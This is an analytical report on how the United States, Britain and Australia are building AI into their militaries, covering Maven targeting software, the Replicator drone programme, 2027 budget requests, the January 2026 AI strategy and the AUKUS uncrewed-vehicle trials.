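# The Military AI Competition among China, Russia and the AUKUS States

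## What it means to build AI into a force structure

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of AI in weapons, in systems that help commanders decide, and in cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. This list comes from *Frequently asked questions*, a public guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). China, Russia and the AUKUS partners (Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are trying to build AI into their forces, and each justifies the effort partly by what its rivals are doing.

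The five states differ greatly in military spending. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks arms spending, put the 2025 totals at $954 billion for the United States, about $336 billion for China, about $190 billion for Russia, $89 billion for Britain and $35.3 billion for Australia. These totals cover whole militaries and do not show what any state spends on AI.

AUKUS dates from September 2021 and has two parts. Under Pillar I, Australia is to acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Under Pillar II, the three states develop advanced technologies together. The Australian Department of Defence lists six fields: quantum technology, cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, hypersonics, and autonomy and AI. The National Law Review notes that Pillar II has drawn some criticism for moving slowly compared with the submarine programme. The partners did not announce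 its first "signature project" until May 2026. The project covers payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with delivery from 2027.

Two confrontations shape most of the planning. In the western Pacific, the danger is a war over Taiwan, a self-governing island that Beijing claims. Chinese military drills around the island grew in scope and complexity in 2025, and according to SIPRI Taiwan raised its military spending by 14 per cent, the largest rise since at least 1988. In Europe, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has turned into a war of attrition, and states on NATO's eastern side are arming quickly. Poland spent 4.5 per cent of its national income on its military in 2025. Long-range aircraft and submarine hunting matter more in the Pacific because of the distances there, while forces at the front in Ukraine use up cheap drones in great numbers.

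### Four uses

Militaries use AI to sort sensor data and propose targets. During an exercise in July 2025, AUKUS forces ran jointly developed algorithms aboard an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft. The software analysed sound from sonobuoys, which are floating listening devices, to find submarines faster than human operators could alone, according to the Australian Department of Defence. On land, similar software can propose a person as a target because their movements resemble those of people already under suspicion.

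AI can also give an uncrewed system some autonomy, so that it handles part of its own navigation or mission. For example, radio barely penetrates seawater, so operators send a large underwater vehicle short acoustic messages, and it has to operate on its own between them.

In planning and command, software compares courses of action, runs war games and drafts plans. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have expanded this use. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes an American start-up's chatbot that was advertised as helping users choose the munition to destroy a given target. Agents are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, such as collecting reports, drafting options and checking each option against available stocks. Blanchard and Bruun judged in mid-2025 that AI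 support for setting a campaign's overall aims was still more an aspiration than a reality.

The remaining uses are logistics, maintenance and office work. A typical program predicts when an engine part will wear out, so that the spare is at the base before the aircraft needs it. Civilian airlines want the same predictions, and much of the software for these uses differs little from what companies buy.

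### Decision support, autonomous weapons and remote control

A decision-support system sorts data, proposes targets or drafts plans for a human who decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by where they are used in the targeting cycle, the sequence by which a military sets its aims, develops a list of targets, carries out attacks and assesses the results. Decision support can be used at any of these stages, while an autonomous weapon operates only during the attack.

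An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one attacks unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. It is unclear how much protection that person provides, because people tend to trust automated output over their own judgement (automation bias).

Former Pentagon officials Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn write in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026) that decision-support systems "are not weapon systems". Blanchard and Bruun accept this distinction but point to equipment that falls into both categories. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages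 by itself. Observers cannot tell which mode a force's crews use just from knowing that it owns Patriots.

Weapons can also be autonomous without modern AI. Some classifications count landmines as autonomous weapons. In the 1980s, long before today's machine learning, the United States fielded the Patriot missile system and a shipborne gun system that fires on incoming missiles. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats autonomous weapons as part of current conflicts. Forces already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often under human supervision.

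A drone may contain no AI. "Uncrewed" means only that nobody is aboard. In October 2024, operators in the United States steered uncrewed craft off Jervis Bay in Australia, and operators at Jervis Bay steered craft off the American coast. A pilot who watches a video feed and moves a stick does the seeing and deciding, whether the drone is across the ocean or a few kilometres away. This distinction matters for interpreting the war in Ukraine. SIPRI reports that Russia has moved towards buying cheap weapons in high volume and has rapidly expanded its use of drones. This is good evidence of a turn to attritable equipment, meaning equipment cheap enough to lose in numbers without crippling the force, but much weaker evidence about Russia's use of AI.

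### Five steps to an embedded capability

A military's force structure is its units, equipment, people and command arrangements, as opposed to its plans or experiments. The Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021) treats the number and type of combat units, including their people and equipment, as the main determinant of what the US military can do and what it costs. Typical units are the armoured brigade and the aircraft carrier strike group.

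Building AI into a force structure means funding it, fielding it and training personnel to use it. Progress divides into five steps, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Step | What proves it | What observers may mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated policy | A published strategy, directive or ministerial decision | A speech about the future of war |
| Experiment | A trial with a known date, conditions and result | A model at an air show, a vehicle in a parade, a company video |
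| Funded purchase | Approved money and a signed contract with quantities | A budget request, or a sum that also covers other things |
| Fielding in units | Regular units hold the system and can operate and maintain it | Delivery of test vehicles, or a short deployment to a base |
| Change in doctrine, training and organisation | New manuals, courses, posts and units, and exercises that depend on them | A new office or job title |

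The Pentagon already has a test for whether a system has been fielded. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, says that a system generally reaches "initial operational capability" when some of the units due to receive it have it and can use and maintain it. "Full operational capability" requires the same of all the units due to receive it. Both definitions refer to units in the force structure, so a prototype that works well for its manufacturer does not meet either one.

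The steps need not come in this order. An army at war may give its soldiers the equipment first and write the manual afterwards. But a capability fielded without changes to doctrine, training and organisation is fragile. It may depend on a few enthusiasts or on the supplier's engineers, and commanders may leave it out of their plans.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Displaying an object at a parade or air show establishes that it exists and that a government wants others to see it, but reveals nothing about its software or whether any crew has trained with it.

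Budget requests can be just as misleading, though they look more solid. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, roughly 240 times the $225.9 million it had received the year before. Most of the money depended on reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills outside the yearly defence appropriation, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Descriptions of the spending also vary. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that a Pentagon official described a nearly identical figure, $53.6 billion, as money for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", the last of which means supplying forces under attack. The *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the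 Defense Department), requests $102.5 billion under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". None of these figures measures AI spending, and Congress may not appropriate the amounts requested.

The Pentagon has an incomplete picture of its own AI work. The Washington Times (2026), citing a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, wrote that the Pentagon's research and engineering office estimates it knows of only 70 to 80 per cent of what the armed services are developing in AI and several other fields. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had already found that the department's AI strategies did not fully describe the resources they would need. DefenseScoop's *GAO urges Pentagon to better define and identify its AI workforce* reports GAO's finding that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce.

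Russia is even harder to assess because of its secrecy. SIPRI estimates that about 79 per cent of Russia's National Defence budget for 2025 was classified, up from 73 per cent in 2024. Openness also skews comparisons, because American auditors publish their own side's failures and closed governments have little reason to publish theirs. A lack of public information from Russia or China is poor evidence of either weakness or hidden strength. If the Pentagon cannot fully count its own projects, outside estimates of Chinese and Russian projects should have wide margins of error.

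Suppliers and officials may apply the term "AI" to a language model, an image classifier or an autopilot built on decades-old techniques. It is therefore more useful to ask which task the software performs and what a human still does.

### The Ghost Bat, from model to squadron

The MQ-28A Ghost Bat is an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed in Australia to fly alongside crewed aircraft, a type that air forces call a collaborative combat aircraft. Australia's defence minister unveiled a full-scale model in February 2019 at the Avalon Airshow near Melbourne. Janes put the government's investment at A$40 million. Boeing (2019) described the project as a research activity that would produce a "concept demonstrator". The company planned a first flight for 2020 (UPI, 2019), but the aircraft first flew in 2021, according to Shephard Media's *Boeing's MQ-28A targets key 2028 date as Block II ground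 tests begin* (2026).

Years of experiments followed. In 2025 an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft, controlled two Ghost Bats at once in a simulated combat mission. On 8 December 2025 a Ghost Bat shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile. A crewed fighter relayed the targeting data and the E-7A's crew gave the authority to fire, so the Ghost Bat did not act as an autonomous weapon in that test, regardless of how much of the flying it did itself.

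The next day, in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press conference, Sydney* (2025), the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, announced that the government intended the Ghost Bat to join the air force and that A$1.4 billion would take it "from testing and prototyping into production". The National Defence Strategy of 2024 had already made uncrewed and autonomous systems a priority. The money buys six Block 2 aircraft and one prototype of Block 3, the next version of the design. That works out to A$200 million per aircraft, but this figure overstates the unit cost because the money also pays for development, sensors, command systems and ground facilities. Boeing's own contract is worth A$754 million, according to Janes. Conroy's goal is a unit cost of 10 per cent of that of a crewed combat aircraft, and how attritable the Ghost Bat becomes depends on how close it gets to that goal.

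"Operational" has more than one meaning in the Ghost Bat programme. The Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025) applies the word to the six Block 2 aircraft, while Donald's *Full Speed Ahead for Collaborative Combat Ghost Bat* (2026) links initial operational capability to Block 3, the version with internal weapons bays.

*Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) reports that Australia had contracted for 18 Ghost Bats by December 2026, eight of them test aircraft. The bomb drop that Boeing announced is real progress, but it should be classed as an experiment. The aircraft flew itself to the release point, and a Boeing operator on the ground authorised the release. Boeing did not disclose the date or the type of target, and its video shows technicians loading an inert bomb.

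Australia has not yet fielded the Ghost Bat. Arthur (2026), in *Australia prepares for next batch of 'Ghost Bat' warplane buddy drones*, expects the air force to have 10 operational aircraft by 2028. The officer quoted on the missile test by the Australian Department of Defence (2025) commanded a detachment of an experimental flight. Evidence that the aircraft had been built into the force structure would be a regular squadron with its own maintainers, a training course for the crews who direct the aircraft, and tactics that assume its presence. Conroy wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft, so 10 Ghost Bats would be enough for three fighters.

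## The United States: from Project Maven to an "AI-first" force

Maven, the software that American forces use to find and process targets, is much further along than the Ghost Bat. It began as a small pilot in 2017, and in 2026 American forces relied on it in a major war. American plans for large numbers of autonomous drones have moved more slowly, despite far larger budget requests.

### How Maven turns images into proposed targets

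Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 to provide software that would pick out objects in drone video. American drones over Iraq and Syria were recording more footage than analysts could watch. The first algorithms reached units in the field by the end of the year. Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested. The data-analysis company Palantir later supplied the Maven Smart System, which is what most people now mean by "Maven".

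Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly units on one map. Computer-vision models scan the images after training on pictures in which people have labelled objects such as trucks, launchers and ships. The models draw a box around anything similar and attach a label and a confidence score. Katrina Manson (2024), in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, described yellow boxes around possible targets and blue ones around friendly forces and no-strike zones.

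An analyst then checks the detection against other sources. A radar signal from the same spot, for example, would support the label "air-defence launcher". If the evidence supports the detection, the analyst nominates the object as a target. Other staff check whether an attack would be lawful and estimate the danger to civilians, then pass the nomination to a commander, who approves or rejects it. The software can also suggest which aircraft or artillery unit should attack and with which munition, and it can send the approved target to the unit that will fire. Maven is therefore a decision-support system in which people decide at several points, but the software has already influenced what they see at each one.

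Maven has spread well beyond the drone units that first received it. The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters in North Carolina, tested it in a long series of exercises. Emelia Probasco found in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University, that about 20 people there could do roughly the same work as a targeting staff of more than 2,000 had done during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon signed a $480 million contract with Palantir in 2024 and raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion in 2025. By then the system had more than 20,000 active users, according to DefenseScoop. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had ordered in a letter that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

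Maven's speed is better documented than its accuracy. Manson reported that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Image models have improved since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the version in use in 2026. But the drop in snow is an example of a general weakness of image models, which do worse in conditions that differ from those in their training images.

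### The war on Iran and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). This strike rate is strong evidence that the US military can use Maven at scale in wartime, but weaker evidence of how much the software contributed. Planners prepare target lists for possible wars long in advance, and the total does not separate listed targets from those that Maven helped to find.

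One strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to a September 2026 report in Outlook India. At the time, Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision, and he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

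These accounts are largely compatible. If a database still listed the building as a military site, Maven could have displayed the record as designed, and Palantir could truthfully say the software had not malfunctioned. The officials could also be right that people relied on Maven too much, if automation bias kept a reviewer from asking how old the record was.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Without them, outsiders cannot establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether the target came from an older list, how recent the images were, or who received the warnings and when. The strike shows that a force with a very advanced targeting system can still make a catastrophic error, but it is not yet evidence that an algorithm misidentified a school. A faster process also leaves less time to find a bad record before someone acts on it.

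### Replicator and its successor

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose in combat within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion on it over two years. Its purchases included the Switchblade 600, a small missile that can circle an area before diving at a target. A human operator selects that target, so some of what Replicator bought was less autonomous than its publicity implied.

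Press accounts put deliveries in the hundreds when the deadline passed in August 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that autumn that some of the chosen systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to manufacture. Officials also struggled to find software that could direct large numbers of drones from different makers. Reuters described a Navy test off California in which one uncrewed boat stalled and another ran into it. Replicator got equipment under contract faster than is usual for the Pentagon, and some of it reached units. But it did not produce the mass that Hicks had promised, and the coordination software proved at least as hard to get right as the machines.

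The Pentagon then moved the whole Replicator portfolio from the Defense Innovation Unit, its office for working with technology companies, to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* describes this manager as "the single joint integrator" for all such programmes. DAWG became a deputy office under the manager, alongside the counter-drone task force, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The manager also took over software for autonomy and swarming.

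### The $54.6 billion request

The Pentagon wants $54.6 billion for DAWG in 2027, mostly through reconciliation. That is about 3.6 per cent of the $1.5 trillion defence request. Some commentary wrongly puts the share at 15 per cent, possibly by dividing by the $350 billion reconciliation request instead of the whole budget.

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $53.6 billion for "Drone Dominance", which appears to be nearly all of the same money. The $53.6 billion breaks down as follows.

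| Purpose | Request ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems for air, sea and land | 16.9 |
| Defence against hostile uncrewed systems, at more than 250 sites | 14.4 |
| Supplying autonomous forces under attack | 13.5 |
| "Collaborative autonomy": software and controls that let machines work together | 4.5 |
| "Force generation": people, exercises, integration and upkeep | 4.3 |

Less than a third of the money would buy uncrewed systems. About 8 per cent would go to the coordination software that Replicator lacked. The smallest item, force generation, would pay for the operators, planners and exercises needed to put the drones to use. The public document gives no quantities for the drones and refers readers to classified material.

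The largest AI item in the Department of War's request is $46 billion for computing infrastructure, which is separate from the drone funding. Much of the infrastructure would be owned by the government, and it would include regional centres near the main military headquarters and containerised computers for use close to the front. The department describes its current disconnected computing clusters as inefficient and unaffordable. Another $2.4 billion would go to "AI-enabled deterrence", the details of which are classified.

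Congress had enacted none of these sums by late August, when CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* reviewed the budget. The Senate's defence spending bill was still a draft on 19 November (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). Both chambers had passed stopgap bills over the summer. Under a stopgap, the Pentagon generally cannot start new programmes or raise production rates without a specific exception, and money from an earlier reconciliation law does not carry over, so it cannot pay for an expansion like DAWG's.

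Congress is unlikely to approve the full $350 billion requested for defence through reconciliation. The House and Senate budget resolutions allowed $60 billion, and Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) expected most of that to replace munitions and meet other costs of the Iran war. Forecast International reported that Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Republicans can pass a reconciliation bill alone because it needs only a simple majority, but they will lose that ability when the new Congress meets in January.

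A House Appropriations Committee bill provides $1 billion for DAWG through ordinary appropriations, more than four times its 2026 budget of $225.9 million but under 2 per cent of the request. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if reconciliation failed, the department would consider how many "exquisite weapons and systems" it was willing to give up for low-cost autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Congress would also have a say in that trade, and many of its members represent the places where those traditional weapons are built.

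### Collaborative combat aircraft

*Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* (Klare, 2025) describes a "high-low" strategy that combines cheap drones with fewer, more capable and more expensive uncrewed vehicles. The more expensive vehicles include the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, the American counterpart of the Ghost Bat. Pilots would use these aircraft for tasks such as searching an area or carrying extra missiles.

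General Atomics and Anduril built the first designs and flew their prototypes for the first time in August and October 2025, respectively. The Air Force has used 1,000 aircraft as a planning figure and set up an experimental unit in Nevada to develop tactics for them. The work is still experimental and paid for with development money, and regular squadrons would be unusual so soon after a first flight.

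The collaborative combat aircraft programme depends less on the outcome of reconciliation than DAWG does, because the $14.4 billion "Air Superiority" part of the mandatory request is for crewed aircraft such as the F-35 and has no line for the programme.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is to have "service-like authorities", which would let it buy equipment as well as direct operations. Hegseth also announced new military job categories for autonomous systems in every service. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a four-star command for robotic warfare in its defence policy bill, according to Novelly (2026) in *Senators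 want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*.

Hegseth wants a full unified combatant command, at the same level as Central Command or Cyber Command, and creating one requires legislation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets two deadlines. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not act, the officials in charge write, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command might then exist in some form, but without the independent buying power that is supposed to distinguish it.

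The new job categories could matter more than the headquarters, because people with a career in autonomous systems would keep the skills in the force after individual programmes end. Those skills can easily disappear. An airborne infantry battalion had taken on a specialised drone mission based on lessons from Ukraine, but that September the Army decided to return it to ordinary infantry duties after an exercise in Germany, and four members of Congress from both parties wrote to object, Lawrence (2026) reports in *Lawmakers with ‘deep concerns’ press Army leadership*. The battalion had trained for the kind of war that Hegseth says the whole military must prepare for, though it is a small part of the Army, which may have good reasons to want its paratroopers back.

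### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth signed the current AI strategy on 9 January 2026. The memorandum, issued by the Department of War (2026), orders the military to become an "AI-first" force and starts seven "pace-setting projects":

- Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.
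- Ender's Foundry builds AI-enabled simulations.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence about enemy equipment into new weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant applies AI to deterrence, though the memo explains little about how.
- GenAI.mil gives commercial AI models to the department's three million civilian and military staff.
- Enterprise Agents uses agents for administrative work.

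Each project has one leader, reports monthly to senior officials, and had to give a first demonstration to its intended users within six months. Successful demonstrations would count as experiments on the five-step scale. The strategy's rules on data and speed are more likely to have lasting effects.

Hegseth gave the services 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data to the Chief Digital and AI Office, because an AI system cannot search information that another office refuses to share. Anyone who denies the Chief Digital and AI Office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. The office must also make suppliers' newest models available within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by law. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may have their funding reviewed.

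Hegseth argues that the United States is in a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Whether he is right depends on how the AI is used, but his memo applies the same principle to a chatbot whose poor summary wastes a few minutes and to an agent that helps plan strikes and may cause irreversible harm.

The strategy also departs from earlier policy. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles requiring AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last required that people be able to switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways. A 2022 plan assigned offices to put the principles into practice. The January memo does not mention them, and its section headed "Responsible AI" instead rejects "utopian idealism", bars models with ideological "tuning", and requires officials to bring existing AI guidance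 into line with the memo. Hegseth did not formally repeal the principles, and US law and the Pentagon's separate directive on autonomous weapons still apply. But an official who wants to delay a system because its decisions cannot be traced now has less written support.

The memo also requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", a demand that became central to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it contributes to missions. Hegseth ordered measures of deployment speed as well, but the memo names no measure of how often systems make errors or how serious they are.

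### GenAI.mil in daily use

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and the department later added models from other companies. By February 2026 the department counted more than a million unique users, about a third of those eligible, which is fast for an organisation known for buying software slowly. The total includes people who logged in only once, so it measures reach better than regular use. It does not show whether staff finish their work sooner or make fewer mistakes.

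Most of this work resembles what office workers do with chatbots elsewhere, such as summarising documents, drafting memos and writing code. Having a million people use chatbots this way does not directly make a force more capable in combat, but it could help indirectly, because staff who use these tools every day learn where they fail. That experience may be valuable when similar models appear in planning and targeting software. The department also wants AI for intelligence reports, cyber operations, manufacturing and maintenance, and its $500 million request for the pace-setting projects covers all of these.

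### How far each use has gone

Applied to the four uses of military AI, the five steps give an uneven result.

| Use | Furthest step with good evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting sensor data and proposing targets | Fielding in units, with wartime use | Public evidence on accuracy, and findings on Minab |
| Autonomy in uncrewed systems | Fielding in small numbers | Mass, shared control software, and trained units that last |
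| Planning and command | Experiment, with some tools in use through Maven | Proof that agents can plan reliably in war |
| Logistics, maintenance and office work | Fielding, mainly of chatbots | Evidence of better results, and new working methods |

Targeting comes closest to the fifth step. The 18th Airborne Corps changed how it organises targeting around Maven, and a force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day with Maven's help has come to depend on it. Autonomy in uncrewed systems has received the most attention and the largest budget request, but it is further behind, and the command that would organise it does not exist yet. Planning is the hardest use to place. Maven already suggests which unit should attack a target, but drafting a campaign is a much larger task.

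### Doubts about testing and buying

Critics worry that the Pentagon is weakening its own checks while it speeds up. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing, which judges whether weapons work under realistic conditions, from about 94 staff to 46. He said the office did redundant work that the law did not require and that the cut would save $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, but the cut left fewer independent staff to tell Congress when a test was too easy.

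Hegseth's strategy uses a different method to find faults. Operators receive a system early, report problems within days, and soon get an updated version. This works well for frequent, visible failures, such as a drone losing its connection or a program crashing, but much less well for rare errors. A system may make thousands of routine detections before it labels a school as a military building, and the operator may not notice the mistake. Finding such errors requires testers to look for them deliberately, using difficult images and old records, before forces use the system in combat.

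Some in Hegseth's own party also have doubts about acquisition. The Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee objects to paying for long-term programmes with one-time reconciliation money, because companies will not build factories without steady orders. It also found that the Pentagon had committed only half of the money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. CSIS is concerned about oversight, because most of the reconciliation request sits in accounts that the defense secretary's office controls, with little public detail on what it would buy. This gives officials flexibility but makes it harder for Congress to notice before a deadline passes that a programme is falling short, as Replicator did.

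Officials reply that the old system is itself the danger. Hegseth argues from the war in Ukraine that no single type of drone wins wars, so the military needs a system that can adapt, and buyers should work directly with the troops who use the equipment. This argument is strong for cheap drones, which may be obsolete before officials finish the paperwork for a traditional programme. But Replicator also had senior support and permission to move quickly, and it fell short because of unreliable equipment, slow factories and missing software. Faster contracts would help with only some of those problems.

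## Britain, Australia and joint work under AUKUS

Britain and Australia have far smaller military budgets than the United States. Britain's best-documented AI work is on targeting software for its army, while Australia has concentrated on uncrewed vehicles, especially at sea. Under AUKUS Pillar II, both are working with the United States to make such systems compatible, and the publicly documented work so far consists mostly of trials.

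### Britain's targeting web and its data

The British government published its Strategic Defence Review in June 2025. One of its main AI projects is a "digital targeting web", due in 2027, for which ministers promised more than £1 billion. The web would connect the sensors and weapons of different services. If a ship's radar found a target, for example, a commander could choose to respond with a fighter, a drone or a cyber attack.

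The British Army started early with ASGARD, a network of drones, targeting software and weapons that it took to a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025. ASGARD is supposed to cut the time between seeing a target and striking it from hours to minutes. Its targeting software is a decision-support system, like Maven.

CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that 26 suppliers are to provide AI decision support for ASGARD under a framework agreement worth £900 million. A framework sets terms and a ceiling for later orders, so the ministry may spend much less. The government also earmarked £4 billion for autonomy in its 2025 Spending Review and aims to spend 10 per cent of the equipment budget on "novel technologies", a much broader category that includes AI. ASGARD has therefore moved past the experiment stage and partly into funded purchasing, while the targeting web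 as a whole is still a funded policy.

In August 2026 Britain also gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, a platform for training military AI (UK government, 2026). According to The Jerusalem Post, its developers built it around 5 million annotated battlefield images. Labelled images from real combat are hard to obtain, and these should help most with recognising Russian equipment in Europe, where the British army expects to fight.

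Britain's September 2025 partnership with Palantir covers AI for planning and targeting. According to the UK government's announcement, Palantir may invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain; this figure is not the value of a British order. In September 2026 the Ministry of Defence and the Pentagon entered a partnership on AI and autonomy, which remains stated policy until it leads to contracts or changes in military units.

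These foreign ties conflict to some extent with a government directive of March 2026 that tells departments to favour British AI suppliers. The ministry's own AI rules also require it to check that foreign export controls will not stop it from modifying or operating what it buys.

Buying software faster may be easier for Britain than keeping it reliable afterwards. In April 2026 the ministry opened a three-month fast lane for software, AI and off-the-shelf equipment. Contracts above £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. But a model's accuracy can fall as an enemy changes its equipment or tactics, and CSIS warns that a system that did well in tests can fail six months into use. The ministry's rules require monitoring, but its standard contracts do not yet include specific terms for it. A 2025 parliamentary inquiry found that there were too few AI specialists and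 that they had little influence on purchasing decisions. Britain is weakest on the fifth step, which covers training and organisation.

### Australia's three uncrewed fleets

Australia's main uncrewed programmes are at different stages.

| System | Money | Numbers | Furthest step with good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost Bat, a jet that flies with crewed aircraft | A$1.4 billion, announced December 2025 | 18 under contract, eight of them test aircraft | Funded purchase |
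| Ghost Shark, an extra-large undersea vehicle | A$1.7 billion, contract signed September 2025 | "Dozens"; exact number not public | Funded purchase, with deliveries under way |
| Bluebottle, a small surface vessel | A$176 million for 40 more, announced 2026 | 55 when the order is complete | Fielding |

The American company Anduril builds the Ghost Shark in New South Wales. In the Australian Defence Ministers' release *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (19 October 2026), Conroy said that vehicles were "rolling off the line at an increasing rate" and reaching the navy. The ministers did not say how many had been delivered, but they described possible payloads for Australia's uncrewed vessels, including supply caches, sea mines and aerial drones. The A$1.7 billion is part of up to A$5.8 billion for uncrewed undersea warfare over ten years, so Australia is planning for much more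 than one type of vehicle. If navy crews could operate and maintain the Ghost Shark without relying on Anduril's engineers, that would prove it had been fielded.

Bluebottles are much simpler than the Ghost Bat. They run on solar, wind and wave power and can watch a stretch of ocean for long periods. The new order works out to A$4.4 million per vessel, based on the price in *AUKUS Pillar II developments* (McHerron, 2026). The navy already has 15 in what the government describes as an operational fleet. Bluebottles are further into operational use than the Ghost Bat partly because they do less. They need enough autonomy to hold a course and report what their sensors detect, but not software that can manage an air battle.

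### The trials, from Upavon to San Diego

The AUKUS partners held their first joint trial of AI and autonomy in April 2023 at Upavon, in southern England. Drones from the three countries worked as a swarm to detect and track military ground vehicles. Engineers retrained models while the drones were in the air and exchanged models between the nations' drones. Normally, they collect new images, label them, retrain a model and install it before the next flight. If an enemy welds cages onto its tanks and a model stops recognising them, a force that can retrain models during flight may fix the problem within hours. Later that year, a trial in South Australia exposed robotic ground vehicles to electronic, laser and GPS attacks.

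Project Convergence, a large exercise hosted by the United States, came next in 2024. Several drones from each country flew in the same airspace while a joint team retrained models and loaded them onto the aircraft. A human operator used the drones to locate, disable and destroy ground targets, according to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*. The government said the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven". It did not publish detection rates or say how often the models were wrong.

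In October 2024 the partners steered each other's uncrewed craft across the Pacific, which tested shared control and communications more than AI. They extended this work at Talisman Sabre, an exercise in Australia in July 2025. Operators at Jervis Bay controlled Excalibur, a very large British undersea vehicle in British waters, then handed control back to Britain, as GovCon Exec's *AUKUS Partners, Japan Test Underwater Communication at Talisman Sabre* describes. Japan joined a related test in which operators used sound to send tasks to an undersea vehicle without making it surface.

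Two other tests at Talisman Sabre made more use of AI. In one, the sonobuoy software on the P-8A patrol aircraft processed data from all three countries' buoys. The Australian Department of Defence gives no figures for false alarms or for how much faster crews found submarines. This test matters for nuclear deterrence because some submarines carry nuclear missiles. In the other test, jointly trained AI models on air, land and sea vehicles helped detect and delay an amphibious landing. A military headquarters directed the simulated strikes.

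Pillar II also includes work outside AI. In mid-2025 the partners compared quantum clocks, which could help forces navigate without GPS, and made the first test flight of their hypersonics project.

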